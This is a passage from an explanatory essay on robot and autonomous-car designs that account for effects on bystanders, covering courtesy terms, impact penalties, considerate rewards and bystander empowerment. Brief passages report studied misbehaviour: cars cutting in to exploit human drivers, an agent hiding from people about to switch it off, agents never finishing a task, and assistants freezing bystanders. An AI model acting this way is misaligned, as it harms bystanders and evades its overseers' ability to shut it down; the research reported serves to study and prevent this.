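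Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that takes such responses into account. This is *interaction-aware planning*, in which a machine predicts how people will change their behaviour in response to its own moves. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, sets out the method in two nested steps (Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*):

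u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

Here x is the traffic situation, u_R and u_H are the series of moves planned by the car and the human driver, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The car first works out the driver's best reply to each plan it might follow. It then picks the plan that gives it the highest reward, given the driver's reply. The car carries out the first move, checks what has changed and plans again.

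The researchers estimated R_H from examples of human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions. They also assumed that the human treats the car's plan as fixed and does not try to influence it. Dragan explains that solving the full game, with each side reasoning about the other, would take too much computation, could have many solutions, and would be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions.

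The car came up with several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a human driver to slow her down, and it blocked two lanes to make her move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get her to go first, because the researchers had given it a higher reward for that outcome.

This car has a detailed model of what the other driver wants, R_H, but uses it only to predict how she will respond. It then chooses the plan that maximises its own reward, R_R. If cutting in would force her to brake hard, the car can predict this correctly and rely on it to get where it is going, but her discomfort counts against the plan only if R_R includes it.

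The team also tested the method on people in a driving simulator. According to Dragan, the car earned significantly more reward with it than when it treated people as obstacles. Her summary does not give the effect on the participants' own rewards, so it is unclear whether the car gained by making them worse off.

Steering someone's response can also be good for them. Dragan describes an experiment in which a robot handed people an object to put down somewhere else. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is comfortable at first, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it on a shelf. The robot predicted this and held the object so that the comfortable grip was also a good one for putting it down. The method was similar to the car's, but the robot's reward was the person's comfort. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* defends influencing drivers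 as a way to make outcomes safer. That defence works if R_R gives enough weight to the other driver's safety, which the two-step method does not guarantee.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that earlier self-driving cars also had selfish objectives. This mattered little because those cars predicted what people would do and kept out of their way. Cars that predicted how people would react to them began to cut in and inch forward at junctions, because better prediction had removed the caution that hid their objectives' disregard for other people.

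Even a much deeper understanding of people would leave this gap. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that machines need to model people's thoughts and intentions, because software that only extrapolates people's paths cannot explain why they behave as they do. He expects such models to help in rare situations, but says it is an open question how they would make up for the lack of examples. They might help a car understand a police officer waving it through a red light. But they would improve only the first of the two steps, and a machine could understand people well and still harm them, as a confidence trickster does.

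### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

Sun and colleagues changed the second step. They gave the car a *courtesy term*, which charges it for the cost it adds to another driver. They work with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better:

C = C_self + λ × max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_H is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is her cost under an alternative used as the baseline. The weight λ sets how much any increase over that baseline adds to the car's total cost. Like the measure of harm proposed by Richens and colleagues, the term compares what happens to a person with a default and does not reward leaving her better off than that. Sun and colleagues decided against adding C_H itself to the car's cost, because the car would then be penalized for trouble it had not caused and might become too cautious.

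In an example with invented costs, a self-driving car is trying to merge into a lane where a human driver is coming up from behind. If the car stays out of her way, her cost is 1.

| The car's move | Her best reply | Car's own cost | Her cost | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead, small gap | Brakes hard | 2 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Merge ahead, large gap | Eases off | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
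| Merge behind her | Keeps her speed | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When λ = 0, the car is selfish and cuts in front of the human driver. It starts to leave a large gap once λ is above one-third, and above 1.5 it merges behind her. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle would also merge behind her, because it would not expect her to make room.

The two parties' own costs total 8 when the car treats her as an obstacle, 11 when the selfish car predicts her reply, and 7 when the car has λ = 1. In this example, prediction raises the total if the car does not value the driver, but lowers it if the car does.

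The selfish car also depends on her paying attention. If she is looking at her phone, as the operator was in Tempe, she may not brake. Suppose the car's penalty for a crash is 100 points. It would still cut in whenever it estimated the chance of a crash to be below about 2%, because 2 + 98 × 0.02 is just under 4. A car with λ = 1 would leave the large gap even if it were certain that she would brake.

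In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the car left the human driver more space as the weight on courtesy (λ) increased, and it merged behind her when she was going fast enough. At a junction, a selfish car turned left immediately and made an oncoming driver brake, while a courteous car waited.

The choice of baseline can decide who goes first, even though the car is courteous under each baseline's definition of courtesy. In another simulation, a human wanted to turn right while the car approached from her left. When C_alt was based on the car carrying on as before, she would have had to slow down anyway, so going first did not count as inconveniencing her, and the car went ahead. When C_alt was based on there being no car, or on the car existing only to help her, the car slowed down and let her go.

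The other remedy is *social value orientation*, a measure that psychologists use for how people divide rewards between themselves and others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

g = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only her own reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and counts her own and the other driver's rewards equally, while one at 90° is altruistic and counts only the other driver's. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

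If the rewards in the lane merge are the costs with a minus sign, a car with φ at −45° or 0° cuts in. At 45° it leaves the large gap, and at 90° it merges behind. The changes come at about 18° and 56°, where tan φ is one-third and 1.5. The courteous car switched options at the same values of λ, because tan φ has the same effect as λ when every option leaves the other driver at or above the baseline cost.

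The two methods differ when an option would leave her better off than the baseline, because the angle rewards the car for helping her and the courtesy term only penalizes it for making her worse off. Suppose the car had been drifting towards her lane, and she would have had to ease off at a cost of 3 if it had carried on. With that as the baseline, the courteous car incurs no penalty for leaving the large gap, so it never merges behind her, however large λ is. A car at 90° still would.

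Both teams tested their ideas on recordings of human drivers on American motorways. Sun and colleagues inferred a cost function from 100 lane changes, then tried it on 53 others. The version with a courtesy term came closer to what the drivers did, which suggests that people make allowances for each other. Schwarting and colleagues studied 92 merges. Treating the drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the prediction error by 5% compared with a model that ignored their interaction. Estimating each driver's angle, and updating it during the drive, reduced the error by 25%.

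These results are good evidence about how to predict drivers, but weaker evidence about how a car should behave. The car estimates other drivers' angles to predict what they will do, while its designer chooses the car's own angle, and the 25% applies only to prediction. An egoistic car would benefit from knowing which drivers are altruists, because it can cut in front of them. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a cooperative car could have a prosocial angle, but also that a car could become more competitive while merging, as human drivers do.

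Copying human drivers would not settle how much weight a car should give to courtesy either. Sun and colleagues warn that human driving may not be the right target for a car, and suggest that designers could make cars more courteous than people, particularly when the cars have no passengers. They admit that the weight is hard to set, and that their car is courteous to only one person. In one simulation, it backed up to block a vehicle behind it so that an oncoming human driver could pass. They treated the blocked vehicle as another machine, but the formula would give no more weight to a person inside it.

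A car designed to accommodate other road users also needs to predict accurately how they will respond to it. Otherwise, accommodating them can do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses to get out of their way.

### Will people take advantage of a car that yields?

Some object that people will exploit courteous cars. If everyone knows that a car always gives way, drivers will push in front of it, pedestrians will step out, and its passengers will make little progress. Schwarting and colleagues make part of this argument, writing that conservative driving leaves self-driving cars "vulnerable to aggressive human drivers".

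The more reliably a car avoids people, the more tempting it is to push in front of it, as another invented calculation shows. Suppose pushing in saves a driver 10 seconds, and she considers a collision as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay. If human drivers fail to brake for her once in 500 times, the risk is equivalent to 20 seconds of delay, so pushing in isn't worth it. If a driverless car fails once in 10,000 times, the risk is equivalent to only 1 second, so pushing in is worth it every time.

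There is much less evidence that people do this. Schwarting and colleagues did not test their claim. They cite an analysis of traffic incidents in California, where human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of crashes. MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, the laboratory's own account of the research, suggests that impatience may be the reason. But a driver gains nothing by hitting the car in front. Schwarting and colleagues themselves attribute many of these crashes to cars that behaved in ways the human did not expect, which is a reason to make cars more predictable but not necessarily pushier. The 57% figure would also be more informative if compared with the share of rear-end crashes among ordinary cars in the same traffic.

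The hospital porters who stopped robots on purpose and the people who tipped over delivery robots in Chicago show that some people interfere with machines that cannot retaliate. But the porters were frustrated with robots that held them up, so a more assertive robot might have made them angrier.

Estimating drivers' angles could give people a new incentive to drive rudely. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, a car waiting to turn left across traffic let two egoistic drivers pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down for it. That is a sensible way to avoid a crash, but it makes considerate drivers wait, and people who noticed could get priority by driving aggressively. The study did not test whether drivers change their behaviour after repeated encounters with such a car.

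The objection is strongest against a rule that the robot must always yield, but neither remedy requires that rule. With λ = 1, the car in the example still merges ahead of the human driver, even though she will have to slow down. A designer worried about exploitation could lower λ a little, or penalize the car only for trouble it causes people who had the right of way.

Hesitation also causes problems, and not only for the car's passengers, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Waymo now wants its cars to cross junctions with failed lights more decisively. This kind of assertiveness is reasonable because it is meant to reduce delays that would occur even if nobody ever took advantage of the cars.

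The case for assertiveness is much weaker around people on foot. A car that nudges into a lane can usually pull back if the other driver does not ease off, and both drivers have some protection from their vehicles. A pedestrian may be injured if a car edges towards her and has misjudged how she will react. A car loses a few seconds each time a pedestrian exploits its caution at a crossing, so a company would need to show that these delays add up to something serious before it taught its cars to make pedestrians hesitate.

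Observers could test this objection fairly easily by counting how often people cut in front of driverless cars and ordinary cars at the same junctions, and repeating the count as residents got used to the driverless cars. If people cut in front of driverless cars more often and the difference grew over the months, that would support the objection. A difference that was constant from the start might only mean that driverless cars leave larger gaps.

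## Can effects on people be added to the goal without listing them all?

The courteous car needed a cost function for the driver beside it, and its designers inferred one from recorded lane changes. Doing this for everyone a hospital robot meets would be much harder. Impact penalties are meant to avoid the need for such functions by lowering the agent's score for any change to its surroundings.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give these penalties a common form:

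total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. Suppose an agent loses 5 points for breaking something. An agent that would save 1 point by walking through a vase will go around it, while an agent that earns 50 points for an omelette will break the eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would protect the vase but make the omelette impossible. But a penalty, unlike a ban, lets a large enough reward outweigh harm to a person, as it did for the hospital cart.

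### What the agent can still reach

The simplest version of d depends on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, define the reachability R(x; y) as the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. If γ is 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. If γ is lower, R also falls as the number of steps increases. The penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline). It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one.

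*Relative reachability* fixes this by counting how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s)}

The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose an agent could bring about ten arrangements of a room. Pushing a box into a corner, where it sticks, leaves four of them reachable, and pushing it sideways leaves eight. The agent can't exactly undo either push, so the simple penalty is 1 for both. The relative reachability penalty is 0.6 for the corner push and 0.2 for the sideways push, so the agent has a reason to choose the less damaging push.

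### What would have happened anyway

A penalty also needs a baseline that separates the agent's effects from everything else that happens. Each of the common baselines can make the agent behave badly.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Bad behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Taking food away from someone about to eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Rescuing a vase for a reward, then putting it back in danger |
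| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaving a door open after going through it |

In one example, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. An agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the person eats it. An inaction baseline instead compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This removes the incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, it can collect its reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

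The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing from then on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues found a gap in this method too, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

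They therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. However, this can again give the agent a reason to return the rescued vase to the belt. Both actions undo something the agent has done, but people want only the door closed.

The choice of baseline would have mattered for the cars that blocked ambulances in Austin. The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so a car that had stopped across a street could stay there without penalty. It would have been penalized for driving into that position only if its software had predicted the ambulance's arrival. With a baseline in which the car had never set out, it would be penalized for as long as it was in the way, provided the penalty counted the ambulance's delay.

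For many machines, "doing nothing" has no clear meaning. For a car travelling at 30 mph, it could mean holding its speed, braking to a stop, or never having left the depot. Krakovna and colleagues leave this choice to the designer.

### Random goals and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a more general idea of what an agent can achieve. In *attainable utility preservation*, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

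penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The penalty is divided by a scale, the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), to make it a proportion. Suppose an agent could score 4, 6 and 10 on three goals if it did nothing, and 4, 3 and 11 after some action. The changes add up to 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20, so the agent loses 0.2λ.

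Turner and colleagues penalize the agent whether its ability to achieve a goal rises or falls. They count gains because an agent that people are about to switch off can improve its prospects on almost every goal by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Perhaps most surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in one of the test environments. Turner and colleagues explain that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve random goals often protects things its designer cares about. They tested this in five gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route, and in another, the agent should not stop a pallet that is on its way to a person. They report that agents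 earned their rewards while avoiding side effects that nobody had specified, although a version that learned without a model of the world failed a test involving its own off-switch.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later. An agent that breaks a vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. The *future-task method* therefore adds a reward for being able to complete possible later tasks:

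r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the task would take from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In this form, the agent takes the sushi because it might need the sushi for a later task. To prevent this, the method imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline and gives credit only for tasks that both agents could finish. When events are predictable, V_i(s) becomes min{V_i(s), V_i(s′)}, where s′ is the state under the baseline. The person would have eaten the sushi under the baseline, so the agent gets no credit for saving it.

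With exact calculation, this version avoided both kinds of mistake. It left the sushi alone, went round the vase and kept boxes out of corners. An agent rewarded only for reversibility pushed a box into a corner every time. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation handled the puzzle but still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

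### An allergy the robot doesn't have

All these measures count what the agent itself can still do, so they protect people only to the extent that harming them limits the agent. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, bumping into the person removes him, and the agent can then no longer reach any state that includes him. The penalty protects him just as it protects a crate. A delivery robot that could climb kerbs would lose no options by parking across a ramp, so the measures would not penalise it for stopping a wheelchair user from crossing there.

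In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) used a simulated kitchen to show that an agent that considers only its own future can still cause problems for others. The agent prepares a meal containing peanuts, and the next person to cook is allergic to them. An agent with no extra reward leaves the mess. An agent that considers its own future cooking spends one step cleaning up, which is enough for itself but not for the next person, who still cannot cook. An agent that considers the next person spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen. In another test, a tall agent that considers only itself puts the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter person who comes next needs an extra step to get it.

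The agent that considered its own future used a simplified version of Krakovna and colleagues' method, without their baseline. But adding a baseline would not have changed the agent's abilities or given it an allergy.

The considerate agent instead receives a reward based on how well other people can expect to do after it has finished:

before the task ends: reward = α₁ × own reward

when the task ends: reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(final state)

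The weights α₁ and α₂ are *caring coefficients*. With α₂ = 0, the agent is oblivious to other people, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward. F depends on a set of possible *value functions*, each of which gives a score V(s) for how well somebody can expect to do from state s. The agent also has a probability P(V) for each. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways:

average: F = Σ P(V) × V(final state)

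worst case: F = the lowest V(final state) among the possible value functions

no-worsening: F = Σ P(V) × min{V(final state), V(starting state)}

Suppose two value functions for bystanders are equally likely. Both start at 10, but after the agent's work one is at 4 and the other at 16.

| Version | F if nothing changes | F after the agent's work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 | 0 |
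| Worst case | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| No-worsening | 10 | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 | −3 |

With both weights at 1 and no discounting, the agent would do this for any gain under the average version. It would need to gain more than 3 points under the no-worsening version and more than 6 under the worst-case version.

The right choice depends partly on what the two value functions represent. If they are two guesses about one person, the agent is gambling with her interests, and an average is a common way to assess a gamble. If they represent two people, one of them has certainly lost 6 points, and the average doesn't show that loss. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which applies.

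The no-worsening version doesn't fully prevent benefits from offsetting harm either. If a designer adds the two bystanders' scores together in a single value function, the total is 20 before and after, so the agent receives no penalty. Offsetting can also happen within one person's score, as when a robot ruins someone's lunch and makes up for it by doing her washing-up. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the best plan might still cause harm and do "just enough good to counterbalance" it.

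### What the considerate agents did

The three versions lead to different behavior in an experiment where six agents enter a grid from different places, each wanting to play with a doll. If the first agent considers only its own future, it leaves the doll beside its own entrance. Under the average version, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any agent must make is as short as possible. Under the no-worsening version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of the six.

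A small weight on other agents' scores can prevent a lot of harm when the acting agent gives up little by being considerate. In one experiment in the 2021 version, two agents share a workshop with a single key. A selfish agent walks off with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123 because it cannot finish. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it whenever α₂, its weight on the other's score, is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Above 1, it also lets the other agent go first, which moves 8 points from itself to the other without changing the total. When the agents took turns instead, a very high weight made the first agent carry materials for the second, which greatly lowered its own score and reduced their average.

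People with unusual needs may require a much higher weight. In another test, the agent has to leave a mail-room key in one of three places. Two of five people can get into the nearest place, four into the next, and all five into the furthest. The agent assigns each person an equal chance of needing the key next. It chose the nearest place when α₂ was 1, the next when it was 5, and the furthest only when it was 25. At a weight of 5, including the fifth person is worth only 5 × 0.2 = 1 step to the agent. In the worst-case version, her score would determine F regardless of her share of the population.

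Giving one person's interests a large weight can also lead the agent to inconvenience someone else. In a third test, the agent's shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points each time someone walks through. The agent walks around the garden when it gives the owner's interests a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it also gives up 50 points to put up a fence, because keeping one other walker out then counts as 200 points. The fence makes that walker take the longer path too, even though the agent gives his interests the same weight as its own.

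### When caution stops the work

If the penalty is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the whole scale, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. At the default λ of 0.67, the reward is 0.33. If λ is above 1, the reward is negative and the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. If people are nearby, this is safer than starting low.

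*Be Considerate* describes how an agent may avoid ending its task if it is penalized for its effect on others only when the task ends. Suppose the agent loses 50 points for finishing and 0.3 for each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Carrying on forever loses it a discounted total of 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30 points, so it scores higher by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting, and the agent has some way of finishing for certain.

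Setting the weight by hand may not be necessary. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight, λ, while the agent runs. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can limit how often errors occur, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That would be more useful than a fixed guess, but an outcome counts towards the rate only if somebody recognises it as undesirable. A company that never hears about a blocked wheelchair user could block her every day and still stay within the limit.

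### Where do other people's values come from?

How well a considerate agent protects people depends on its value functions. In most of the *Be Considerate* experiments, the researchers gave the agent correct ones. The 2021 version suggests that designers could obtain them by watching people, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but says that the researchers had not tried to solve this problem. If the functions are wrong, the agent may harm people while scoring well on consideration. Different people's scores may also be on different scales. If one person's scores run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1,000, the agent will mostly serve the second person unless someone adjusts the weights.

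Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to avoid using separate value functions for other people. Their agent uses what it has learned about its own rewards to estimate how well it would do in somebody else's place, then aims for a weighted average of its own value and this estimate. They tested it with a robot that shares a room with a cat, where each can injure the other in a collision. A selfish robot harmed the cat more often and survived longer as a result, because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat.

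This is a sensible way to generalise from collisions, since they harm most bodies. It would fail in the peanut test, because an agent with no allergy would imagine itself cooking safely in a kitchen that somebody had only wiped down. The robot also needed to know where the cat was even when the cat was out of sight.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next, and it does not require knowing what anybody wants. If a woman can step in four directions and each leads to a different place, her choice carries 2 bits of information about where she will be. If a robot blocks her way so that only two equally likely outcomes remain, this falls to 1 bit. If she ends up in the same place whatever she does, it is zero.

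Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used this to study machines that help one person in a space shared with others. Their paper first appeared in November 2025, and they have revised it since. They define *bystander disempowerment* as the bystander's loss of empowerment compared with a reference assistant:

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

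J_B is the bystander's expected total empowerment over the whole run, with later moments discounted. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her.

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's prospects of empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, across the situations it meets. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If η × δ is greater than ε, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. For example, ten extra trade-off actions that each lower her prospects by at least 0.5 outweigh gains of up to 3 from its other changes in behavior.

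This condition is close to saying that the bystander loses if her losses exceed her gains, and it does not predict which assistants will meet it. It is more useful as a guide to where to look. Yang and colleagues show that closing a bottleneck counts as a trade-off action if it helps the user while cutting off the bystander, so doorways, lifts and kerb ramps are obvious places to check.

They then trained assistants in 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 grids, 100 for each level of capability. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither kind received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table shows how often the assistants disempowered the bystander.

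| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater capability did not always increase the harm to the bystander. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help its user, so perhaps it got in the bystander's way less often. But the choice of objective mattered much more once the assistant was powerful. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, the assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered her in 96 of 100 grids. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with its user's goal. The other assistant already assumed that she would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment,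 so it had less reason to stop her. If so, it spared her because of how it predicted her movements, not because it gave her any weight, and a better forecast might remove that protection.

The percentages do not show how often assistants would disempower people in real buildings. The program that generated the grids always started the user in a spot where boxes could trap him. The definition also counts any loss, however small. If the experiments did the same, an assistant that affected the bystander at random would disempower her in about half the grids. The rates between 43% and 61% are therefore hard to interpret without the size of the losses, though the 96% rate is far too high to be chance.

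The baseline is a problem here too, because the reference assistant moved at random, which sometimes helps people by accident. In one grid, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves her there because freeing her would not help its user. It has disempowered her compared with the random assistant, but compared with one that does nothing, it has only failed to help, like the passer-by with no duty of care in the discussion of counterfactual harm.

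Empowerment also misses some kinds of harm. A pedestrian drenched by a passing car can still walk wherever she could before. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another. A robot that blocked the way to the toilet but cleared the way to a broom cupboard might leave a patient's empowerment unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, in 110 further grids. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Counting both people equally raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's reward. Buyers may not want an assistant that works this way, and the researchers say there is no agreement on whom to put first.

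### Several machines in one corridor

A robot that seems harmless when tested alone can also cause harm when it works alongside others. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes little or no trouble, but several at once block the corridor for workers. If each robot were penalized only for its separate effects, the penalties would be almost zero.

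Their system, RECON, calculates a joint penalty and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it:

b_i = ½ × (maximum penalty + ε + joint penalty − lowest penalty robot i could have achieved)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Each robot's share of the joint penalty is its b_i divided by the total for all robots. Suppose the joint penalty is 10 and the maximum is 20. Two robots could each have cut the penalty to 6 by carrying a smaller shelf, and a third had no way to reduce it. Their values of b are 12, 12 and 10, so the third robot gets 29% of the blame, against 35% for each of the others. The formula assigns more blame to robots that could have helped, but it barely distinguishes them from one that couldn't.

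Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested RECON on two small wheeled robots, which made deliveries around areas that stood for coral reefs. Robots that ignored side effects encountered the states that caused them at a rate of 40%. A version of the considerate reward, modified for several robots, did worse at 47%. The researchers explain that with so few robots the joint penalty was smaller, so each robot was less careful. RECON reduced the rate to 10%, although the layout made some side effects unavoidable. The 47% result suggests caution about adapting a considerate reward to several machines, but it isn't a fair test of the original, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed for a single learning agent.

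RECON puts the robots' tasks first and reduces side effects only as far as those tasks allow. That may be acceptable when the side effect is a mild inconvenience to warehouse staff. But unless its designer had allowed at least 6 steps of slack, the hospital cart would still drive among the patients, because that route takes 20 steps and the service corridor takes 26.

### From grids to streets

Most of these results come from worlds with a few dozen squares, where the agent can make thousands of attempts without hurting anyone. Researchers use such worlds because they make each kind of bad behaviour easy to see. The calculations are much harder for a street. If 20 pedestrians could each be in any of 1,000 places, there are 10^60 possible arrangements, and relative reachability averages over all of them. Approximations help. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, Turner and others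 later got attainable utility preservation to work well with just one auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, though one still much simpler than a junction in San Francisco.

People on a street act at the same time as the machine and respond to it. The main version of *Be Considerate* assumes that everyone else waits until the agent has finished, which the paper describes as a fair approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are out. The paper also includes a version in which both act at once, but it still gives the other agent a fixed way of behaving, as Yang and colleagues do with the bystander. None of these agents would learn that porters who get stuck behind a robot may switch it off.

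A penalty also cannot protect someone the software has failed to represent, because every formula here compares states in the machine's model of the world. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's model had nobody under the car, so none of these formulas would have counted moving off as harmful. These methods are meant to protect people whom the goal gives no value, and they depend on other parts of the system to detect those people and predict what will happen to them.

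A hospital basement is a more promising place to start than a street because its corridors are fixed, the same people use them every day, and someone can ask the porters how much a slow robot hinders them. A considerate reward with a separate value function for the porters could have penalized the Danish robots for the time they held people up. The hospital would still have had to decide how many minutes of a porter's time it would give up to have a cart of cutlery delivered.

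## Can a machine learn what bystanders would object to?

Designers can let a robot learn from people's objections once it is at work, instead of working out in advance how much to value a porter's time. The robot starts with information about its task but none about its side effects, and people tell it when it does something they dislike.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a three-step method. The robot first collects feedback on its actions. It then trains a model on that feedback to predict the penalty for actions nobody has commented on. Finally, it plans its task again with the predicted penalties included.

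The task still comes first. The *slack* is the most that the robot may lose on its task in order to reduce side effects. Among the plans that stay within the slack, the robot picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty. This saves the designer from having to convert minutes of delay into square metres of dirty rug. The smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether is

slack = cost of the best harmless plan − cost of the best plan

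The hospital cart needs a slack of at least 6 steps to take the service corridor, which is 6 steps longer. With any less slack, even a very large penalty for injuring a patient doesn't change the route, because the slack is in effect a hard constraint that protects the linen delivery. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and say that the priorities may have to change for anything more serious.

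### What the robot learns from each kind of feedback

The robot draws different conclusions from different kinds of feedback, and some of those conclusions are wrong.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Gives a number for an action the robot picked at random | The number is the penalty |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action the robot picked at random | All rejected actions are equally bad |
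| Correction | Watches the robot, stops it and names an acceptable action | Every other action in that situation is unacceptable |
| Demonstration | Does the whole task | Wherever the robot's plan differs, its own action is unacceptable |

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these in two simulated worlds. In one, a version of the puddle example, a car crossed a grid and lost 1 point per square at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 if not. In the other, a robot pushed a box across a floor where some surfaces were easily spoiled.

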